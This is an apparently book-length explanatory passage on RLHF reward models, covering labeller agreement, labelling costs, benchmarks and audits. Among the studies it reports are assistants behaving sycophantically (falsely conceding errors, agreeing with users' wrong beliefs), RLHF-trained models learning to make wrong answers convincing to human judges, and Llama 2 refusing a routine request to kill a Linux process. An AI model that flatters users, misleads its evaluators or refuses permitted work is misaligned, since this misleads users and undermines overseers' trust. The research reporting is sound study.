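More labels can fix some kinds of error in a reward but not others. Suppose that answer A is better than answer B, and that each labeller independently picks A 60% of the time. A single label is then wrong 40% of the time, the majority of 101 labels about 2% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 labels less than once in a billion times.

If B contains a confident mistake and each labeller picks B 60% of the time, the majority of 101 labels is wrong about 98% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 labels is wrong almost every time. The additional labels still show which answer people tend to choose, but in this case it is the worse one.

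The theorems about the number of comparisons apply only to the first situation. Zhu and colleagues prove that, as comparisons increase, the fitted reward approaches the reward behind people's choices, whether or not those choices match what people want. In the noisy version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. Gains still grew along nearly the same curve, because these mistakes did not favour any particular kind of answer. In Gans's example, the spurious feature is part of what people reward. A million more labels would make the estimates of the rewards, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, more precise, but the bad answer would still rank first.

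Random errors average out only for answers that get more labels. An answer that won its single comparison by luck stays overrated until someone compares it again, however many labels the developer collects on other answers. Developers can fix these errors by choosing more carefully which answers to compare, as well as by collecting more comparisons.

Developers can't tell random errors from systematic ones by collecting more labels for the same pair of answers. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% the other, the majority may be right, or it may have been misled by a confidently worded mistake. Telling these cases apart requires an independent check of which answer is better.

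## How reliable human judgements are and what they cost

Random labelling errors average out as labels accumulate, but errors that most people share do not. Researchers usually measure how reliable labels are by having two people judge the same pair of answers and counting how often they choose the same one. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

### How often people agree

The people who labelled OpenAI's and Anthropic's early data agreed well above half the time, but far from always.

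| Project | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | Two labellers | 72% |
| OpenAI's summaries | A labeller and a researcher | 73% |
| OpenAI's summaries, one type of pair | A labeller and a researcher | 77% |
| OpenAI's summaries, the same type of pair | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two contractors who labelled training data | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two contractors who labelled no training data | 77% |
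| Anthropic's assistant | A crowdworker and a researcher | 63% |

When judging summaries, the researchers disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the contract labellers, so carelessness by the labellers can't explain most of the disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues think much of it came from difficult, subjective comparisons. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries by the same trained policy, the kind developers need when they collect fresh comparisons during training.

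In an earlier OpenAI summarisation project, labellers rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. For the new project, OpenAI worked hard to improve agreement. Labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading the original post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers also tracked agreement on shared questions and dismissed the weakest workers.

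Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly by spot-checking their writing and let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. It hoped that variety would make up for lighter checking. Its lower agreement rate may reflect this approach, or open-ended conversations may be harder to compare than summaries of a single post.

An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that 27% of labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person independently picks it with probability p. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

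agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% then corresponds to a p of 84%, meaning that about one label in six is wrong.

Under the same assumptions, if single labels agree with the researchers 72% of the time, the majority of three labels should agree with them about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured an increase from 72% to 77% on the pairs that had enough labels. If the disagreement had come entirely from pairs on which everyone was guessing, a majority vote would not have helped. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably random error.

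The team still collected only one label for most pairs so it could cover more pairs. Even labels with random errors were useful. Dropping labels that workers had been unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

### Answers that people like too much

Agreement rates can't reveal a mistake that most people make, because those people agree with each other. In one test of the summarisation data, labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the versions. They preferred the edited version 84% of the time overall, but only 76% when the edit shortened the summary, so people seem to have shared a somewhat excessive preference for length.

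Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference that could do more harm, a preference for sycophancy. This is the tendency to seek a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief. The team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features alone. It correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

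Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people chose it, though not always the best. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

A feature that raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% has a small effect in one comparison, but training can magnify it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.24. With InstructGPT's KL penalty, the exact solution to the training objective would multiply the odds of answers with that feature by more than 100,000, though real training stops far short of that.

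Sharma and colleagues also tested five assistants that companies had trained with human feedback. After each answer, the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, the drop seen in Llama 2. These tests show that the assistants were sycophantic, but not that human labels caused it. When the team optimised answers more strongly against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

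The 2023 analysis of people's choices didn't separate agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three sets of human comparisons. A language model judged whether each claim a user had made was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-level scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. In a check of 299 examples, the model's judgements of whether an answer had agreed inappropriately matched those of a majority of human judges 92% of the time.

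| Source of comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People preferred agreeable answers, but not by much, and often when agreeing was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, the difference was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Chatbot Arena was a worrying exception, with a difference of 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, among the largest in the study. In the Community Alignment data, people slightly preferred answers that pushed back against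 such claims.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation, and that much depends on who judges and what they are asked to do. For example, a voter on Chatbot Arena picks a favourite answer to their own question, while the Community Alignment project set out to study differences in values. In his book on the method, Lambert raises the unsettled question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Someone else might be less pleased by an answer that flatters the writer, but using a second person makes long conversations impractical to label, because each turn depends on the answer chosen in the last.

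Even correct labels can teach a reward model sycophancy. If users are right in most of the training examples, the model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how many of the claims in a dataset are valid and rebalancing the data before training.

Tone also influences human judgements. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment that varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their reports of errors. The second result is more serious, because it means that asking people specifically about errors doesn't remove the influence of tone. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on such scores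 makes models more assertive.

People who use an assistant, like those who label its data, can prefer sycophantic answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use sycophantic models again. Participants also trusted these models more and considered them less biased. Replacing paid labellers' ratings with users' ratings would therefore not remove the problem.

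### Wrong answers that become more convincing

The studies so far treat human error as already present in the labels. Training can also change how often people make mistakes, because it changes the answers they judge.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions that had known correct answers. The questions came from QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text, and APPS, a set of programming problems. The team trained models with a standard version of RLHF and gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the rate of false positives, which are wrong answers that people accept as correct, had risen by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

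Nobody had trained the models to deceive. The reward favoured answers that people would approve of, whether they were correct or only looked correct. When correct answers are hard to produce, a model may more easily learn to produce ones that look correct. The team also tried a method that can detect deception deliberately built into a model, but it didn't work on these models.

This result complicates the advice to keep collecting fresh comparisons. In Pong, new labels corrected the reward model because the judge could assess the new behaviour correctly. If a policy has learned to write convincing wrong answers, people will sometimes prefer those answers in the new comparisons, and the next reward model will learn those mistakes. An agreement rate measured before training may therefore overstate how good later labels are.

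People would probably catch more of the errors with a longer time limit, a search engine or a way to run the code, but comparisons are appealing because they are quick.

### When experts take their time

More time and expertise do not guarantee agreement either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. The proposals came in sets of three that answered the same question, and four researchers scored each set. For every five sets, the researchers worked alone for 90 minutes, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for 60 minutes and revised their scores.

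The team measured agreement between researchers from different discussion pairs, so two people who had persuaded each other didn't count as independent support for the same view.

| Judgements counted | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |

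Across all judgements, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussion didn't help overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that a researcher still felt strongly about after discussion, which made up fewer than one in five.

To build a test, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Many combine proposals from different sets, so often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which proposal scored higher. They estimate from this that experts agree 77% of the time. The figure is 83% when counting only the 50 pairs where another researcher had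 scored both proposals.

The 77% is similar to the agreement rates for summaries and InstructGPT's answers, but the team calculated it after removing most of the cases in which an expert was unsure or saw little difference, whereas the other rates cover ordinary pairs. A company training a reward model on judgements of research proposals would have to discard most of its labels or accept that many of them carry almost no information.

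Stiennon and colleagues reported a much higher figure, with agreement among the researchers rising to about 95% when they discussed comparisons of summaries with each other. Summaries are easier to judge than research proposals, but the 95% also measures agreement between people who had taken part in the same discussion. It therefore doesn't show whether they found the right answer or gave in to a persuasive colleague.

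Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 37% of cases, the cause was something that more care or better preparation could have fixed, such as misreading a proposal, unclear wording or not knowing about earlier work. In another 23%, the researchers expected different results from a technique, which only an experiment could settle. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. The remaining 19% had other causes.

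### When groups want different things

Mistaking a difference in values for an error can produce a reward that suits nobody. Suppose half the labellers are beginners in a subject and half are specialists, and they all compare the same three answers to a question.

| Answer | Reward for beginners | Reward for specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 4 | −4 |
| Technical explanation | −4 | 4 |
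| Mixture of the two | 1 | 1 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, beginners prefer the plain explanation to the mixture 95% of the time, and specialists do so less than 1% of the time. When the developer pools the labels, the mixture beats each of the other two explanations, plain and technical, in 52% of comparisons. A single reward model fitted to the pooled labels therefore scores the mixture highest, though by only 0.08. With enough optimisation, the policy gives everyone the mixture, which is worth 1 to each group, even though each group had an answer worth 4.

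If 60% of the labellers were beginners, their favourite answer, the plain explanation, would score highest. Specialists would then get the answer they like least.

In either case, more labels from the same people would only measure the pooled preference more precisely. A developer who collects one anonymous label per pair can't detect this problem, because a 52% majority looks the same whether two groups disagree strongly or everyone is nearly indifferent. To tell these apart, the developer needs to know which labels came from the same person or group.

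With that information, a developer could train a separate reward model for each group, or let the policy take the user into account. Everyone in the example could then receive an answer worth 4. But a policy that adapts to its users may also agree with them when it should not. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

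A narrow group of people labelled the early datasets. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 21 labellers on the summarisation project who answered a survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none was 60 or older. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data.

To check how much it mattered which contractors it used, OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of them and tested the models on the rest. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors they hadn't been trained on, compared with 72.4% for those they had. The gap is small, but the test didn't measure how well the models would predict the choices of people unlike any of the contractors.

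### What companies pay for judgements

Labels were very cheap in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. They estimated that the labour for one Atari game cost about $36, for 5,000 comparisons made in five hours at the US minimum wage. Computing cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor. They argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, because labour already cost about as much as computing.

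Each of those comparisons took three to five seconds and cost less than one cent. Comparing language model outputs takes longer because people have to read them first. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeller hours for their 64,832 comparisons, which works out to a minute or more each, including quality checks.

Later budgets were much larger. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that Meta paid about $8 million for the human comparisons behind its 2023 chat models. Lambert had first estimated about $20 million, but he had confused prompts with turns of conversation. The $8 million comes to about $5.60 for each of the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta reported, nearly 800 times the Atari price. Lambert put the cost of the whole project at $20 million to $45 million, so the comparisons would have made up 18% to 40% of the total. Meta has not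 confirmed these outside estimates.

In his book, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as small. At $5.60 each, it would buy just under 90,000 comparisons, more than the summarisation project used but only 6% of what Meta collected.

The largest estimate covers the whole industry. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the estimated 2024 revenue of data-labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The total was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

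This ratio is a poor guide to the price of RLHF in particular. The revenue covers every kind of human data, including demonstrations and problems written by experts, and some of it came from customers who trained none of the models on the list. The computing figure excludes the cost of building data centres and of all research before the final run. With those included, computing could easily be the larger expense. Still, the estimate shows that human data had become a major cost by 2024, even though each model needed far fewer labels than words of text.

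Zhu and Kang also calculate the ratio for two individual models, assuming that an expert charges $100 per item.

| Model | Items | Human data at $100 per item | Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-SQL, for database queries | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |
| MiniMax-M1, for reasoning | About 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |

Both models were trained on problems whose answers a program could check, not on the comparisons used in RLHF. The $100 per item is also a guess, and developers can get some such items from other models instead of people. At $10 per item, human data would still have cost about 17 times as much as the computing for one model and 3 times as much for the other. SkyRL-SQL's dataset had only 600 items, yet on these assumptions it accounts for almost the entire cost of training.

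### Why a small number of labels can be expensive

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict procedure for checking comparisons by hand. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and test any code by having a language model run it. They could consult other models but remained responsible for the final choice. When the team removed parts of the procedure, they found that the strict rules were important for the quality of the resulting reward models. Such checking should catch many of the confidently stated mistakes that quick judgements miss, but it takes longer.

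Expert judgements cost even more. The researchers who judged proposals for Baig and colleagues spent about 90 hours on scoring and discussion, at professional rates, to produce 92 usable pairs. Each pair took roughly an hour of expert time, about a thousand times as long as an Atari comparison.

Unreliable labels also raise the total cost because developers need more of them. If each person independently picks the right answer with a fixed probability, the agreement rate determines how much information a label carries.

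| Agreement between two people | Chance that each is right | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 73%, as for InstructGPT | 84% | 0.36 bits |
| 63%, as for Anthropic's assistant | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 53%, as for research proposals before discussion | 62% | 0.04 bits |

By this estimate, a developer would need about eight labels on research proposals to learn as much as from one label on InstructGPT's answers. The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer and that people's errors are independent, so it leaves out shared biases. It still helps explain why difficult tasks are expensive to label, since each judgement provides less information as well as taking longer.

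Developers also pay for labels they never use. According to Lambert, companies that sell labels deliver them in weekly batches, and the first weeks are spent largely on working out the instructions. Buyers expect to discard more labels from the early batches because of poor quality. If a team discards a third of its data, each comparison it keeps costs 50% more. Lambert writes that companies have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used, and he considers this a normal cost of the work.

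Comparisons become less useful as the policy changes, so a developer can't buy one large set and use it for years. Labelling companies plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, especially for subjects in high demand such as mathematics and programming. So a team whose training falls behind schedule often can't postpone the labelling, and may pay people to compare answers from a model it has already lost confidence in. Demonstrations are less time-sensitive because they don't depend on the current policy's answers.

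To benefit from human comparisons, a team needs money, a working training system and experienced staff at the same time. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF instead use reward models that others have trained, or comparisons made by AI models.

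## Tests of the reward models themselves

A team that borrows or trains a reward model needs to know how good it is before using computing time to train a policy with it. The easiest test is to count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, using held-out pairs, which are comparisons kept out of training. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) put the usual maximum at 60% to 75% of pairs.

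That figure is hard to interpret because the labels contain errors. If about 76% of Anthropic's labels are right, as its agreement rate suggests, even a flawless reward model would match only 76% of them. A reward model that matches 74% might be close to perfect, or it might have learned some of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

### Benchmarks with a known right answer

Public benchmarks try to avoid this problem by using pairs in which one answer is clearly better, such as working code and a version with a bug. *RewardBench* (2024), the first to be widely used, covers chat, reasoning and safety. By 2025 the leading reward models scored above 90% on it, and higher scores no longer reliably indicated progress.

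Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, tested 31 publicly available reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. Above about 80% on RewardBench, higher scores often did not come with higher scores on the other benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4% on RewardBench and RM-Mistral-7B scored 80.9%, but their averages over seven benchmarks were 65.0% and 64.9%. QRM-Gemma-2-27B agreed with Chatbot Arena users' votes only 52.3% of the time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

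*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The table shows the results for the best model tested, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

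| Part of RewardBench 2 | What the reward model has to do | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Prefer an answer that is on topic | 98.4% |
| Safety | Prefer the right choice between helping and refusing | 96.7% |
| Factuality | Detect false statements | 84.6% |
| Ties | Treat equally good answers alike | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | Find the correct solution | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | Check a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |

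Ties tests the size of the gaps between scores, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should both score higher than any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the two right answers. Otherwise, training could reward the policy more for always answering "red" than for avoiding mistakes.

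### Longer, better formatted and wrong

A reward model can do well on such tests by recognising the style that good answers usually have. RM-Bench, another benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, separates style from substance. Its wrong answers can differ from the right ones by as little as one word that introduces a factual error, and it includes versions of each answer that vary in length and formatting. In the normal condition both answers have the same style, and in the hard condition the wrong answer has the more impressive style.

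| Reward model | Same style | Wrong answer has the better style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first two models did worse than chance in the hard condition, although both scored about 94% on RewardBench. A policy trained on their scores could gain more by adding length and headings than by correcting an error. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' results from training policies against ensembles, where about half of the answers turned into lists.

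The last row shows that training data can greatly reduce the bias. Liu and colleagues also noticed a possible cause in early experiments that they didn't pursue. When they mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn surface features such as text format. If half the labels favour caution and half favour directness, neither quality predicts which response wins, and formatting may be the best predictor left, even if its correlation with the labels is weak.

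### An audit of one reward model

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on all 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's public comparison data, which was part of the model's training data. The model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. An earlier version, trained only on other data, did so in 43%. The additional training corrected many of those errors but introduced new ones in 8% of all pairs.

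Much of the reward model's 26% error rate on its own training data probably comes from the labels. The team had GPT-4 Turbo judge independently which answers were helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but only 34% of those that both got wrong. When two separately trained models both disagree with a label, the label may well be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. The reward model had only 435 million parameters, so the audit isn't a good guide to how often larger ones fail.

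In the audit's second test, the team had a language model rewrite 1% of the data in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, a drop that bad labels can't explain. Of the features the team tracked, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the preferred answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by about 13%. The effect is small for a single pair, but training can exploit it across thousands of answers.

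### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

If labels contain this much noise, a developer can collect more of them or check the existing ones. Liu and colleagues tested both. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and started with a reward model trained on 80,000 of the better ones. In an early version of the project, they added 12 million unchecked comparisons, which didn't improve the reward model.

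They then checked the data in two stages:

1. Annotators verified a sample of pairs. Language models labelled others, with similar human-checked pairs in front of them as examples. The team trained a reward model on the result, found pairs it got wrong, and looked for more pairs like those. They repeated this eight times.
2. Two reward models, one of them trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the remaining millions. Language models settled cases where the reward model and the original label disagreed.

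Scores rose steadily as the team added more checked data. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a reward model with eight billion parameters to beat the best earlier public one, which had 70 billion. The final version used 26 million pairs. People had fully verified fewer than 500,000 of these, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. The number verified may be far below 500,000, because annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

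The team tested how much its strict checking rules mattered by comparing three ways of having people check data for a reward model. The model's average score was 71.0 at the start.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what a good answer needed | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and strict rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

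The first row, which is closest to an ordinary RLHF comparison, added little. In a related test, having language models filter the data without human examples to guide them added only 0.1 points.

HelpSteer2, a dataset Nvidia released in 2024, puts even more emphasis on quality and has only about 10,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of the popular public datasets and averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks.

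| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| About 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer2, about 10,000 pairs | 63.6 |
| All the public datasets combined | 68.9 |
| Best single public dataset, a mixture from several sources | 69.4 |

The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored slightly higher than the one trained on ten times as many public votes, but clearly lower than those trained on the larger mixtures. The dataset's quality made up for its smaller size against the public votes, but its 10,000 pairs were too few to cover everything the benchmarks test. Nvidia's own 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a version of the same data, averaged 71.6, so a small dataset goes further with a stronger starting model.

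The 12 million pairs failed, but the same number of human comparisons might still be useful. More than 99% of the 40 million pairs contained text written by language models, and language models had supplied many of the labels. Random errors should average out over so many pairs, so the problem was probably systematic errors or too little new information in the pairs. There is some evidence for systematic errors. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6 when the team took pairs that the filters had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and added them to the training data. Many of the original labels were apparently backwards, although the team didn't check this by hand.

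The checked data may also suit the benchmarks unusually well, because annotators gave priority to pairs with an objectively better answer, and most benchmarks consist of such pairs. However, the improvement extends to ordinary preferences, as the new eight-billion-parameter model matched 77.3% of Chatbot Arena users' votes, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor.

Another way to reduce the need for human labels is to train the reward model on a different task first. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained one to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, which requires no human judgement. They then trained it on a small set of answers ranked by people. It predicted preferences in creative writing with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier reward models. But it scores an answer by comparing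 it with a reference answer, which a person or a strong model has to supply for every prompt.

### What the base model fills in

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which already has tendencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for these tendencies by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier tested two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

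The new study tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of such questions, using lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma group ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The same difference appeared in the pretrained models' word probabilities, before any training on comparisons.

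To see whether labels could remove the gap between reward models built on different base models, the team trained pairs of them on the same data and settings, changing only the base model. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

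Ordinary comparisons rarely depend on whether love matters more than freedom. These experiments suggest that when the labels don't settle a question, much of the reward model's answer comes from its base model. Pretraining is probably also why a modest number of labels can work at all, because a pretrained model can already tell a clear explanation from a confused one. Malik and colleagues found that the base model has a similar effect on ability. On mathematics, reward models built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on Llama models ten times larger, and the choice of comparison data made no consistent difference.

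Christian and colleagues mostly tested one-word answers and didn't train policies, so it is unclear how much of the difference would appear in a chatbot's longer replies. A policy's own base model could add to the effect through the KL penalty.

### Whether a better score means a better policy

Lambert and Calandra argue that developers too easily assume that an accurate reward model will lead to a rising reward, and that a rising reward will lead to a useful assistant. They call failures of these assumptions "objective mismatch". One of their examples is the Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Their paper argues from earlier work and contains no new experiments. Fluri and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the same concern, proving that low error in a reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy.

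Malik and colleagues checked how well their benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the best of several answers. They had 113 reward models each pick from 16 answers per question on seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark scores and results on these tests was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to best-of-n performance.

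Benchmark scores were a much poorer guide to how well a reward model would work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 different reward models, starting from an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to around 60, as long as they shared the policy's base model and had trained on similar kinds of prompts. When the base model or the prompts differed, the results were much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

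*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Best-of-n also depends only on this order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well, because it adjusts the policy according to how much better one answer scores than another. The relevant measure is the reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to write.

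Suppose that rewards can range from −1 to 1, and that a policy writes a good, a middling and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Another scores them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 and uses the rest of the range for nonsense that the policy almost never writes. Both rank every answer correctly, but the variance is 2,500 times smaller for the second. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the reward by a given amount:

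minimum time ∝ (reward variance)^(−1/3)

Other things being equal, the limit is about 14 times higher for the second reward model.

They tested this with a simulated judge and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained some reward models on comparisons of the policy's own answers and others on comparisons of other models' answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the gold rewards without changing their order.

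| Reward used in training | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on a half-and-half mixture | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold reward, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

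The squeezed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first two passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. It correlated most strongly with an average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one built to be accurate but to raise the gold reward slowly, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

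Accuracy still matters in longer training, where the gold reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and could fall. High variance also makes the policy learn the reward model's errors faster. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

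The first and third rows of the table also show a weakness in public benchmarks, which consist of other models' answers. Such a benchmark would rank the third reward model well above the first, although the first is more accurate on the answers it will score. Variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In the experiments with public reward models, the best reward model changed from one policy to another.

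Liu and colleagues found a closer link between scores and training results when they trained one Llama policy with four reward models and tested it on four measures of chat quality.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama base, 8 billion parameters | 71.8 | 69.1 | 31.6 |
| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma base, 27 billion | 75.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 |
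| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen base, 4 billion | 75.5 | 77.8 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama base, 8 billion | 84.1 | 85.8 | 40.9 |

The policy had scored 33.2 before reinforcement learning, so training with the weakest reward model made it worse. The best and worst reward models were both built on Llama, like the policy, so a shared base didn't guarantee success. The average of seven benchmarks ranked all four reward models in the right order. On RewardBench 2 alone, the middle two scored almost the same, although one improved the policy by 1.2 points and the other by 5.0.

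## Experiments that replace human judgement with AI judges or automatic checks

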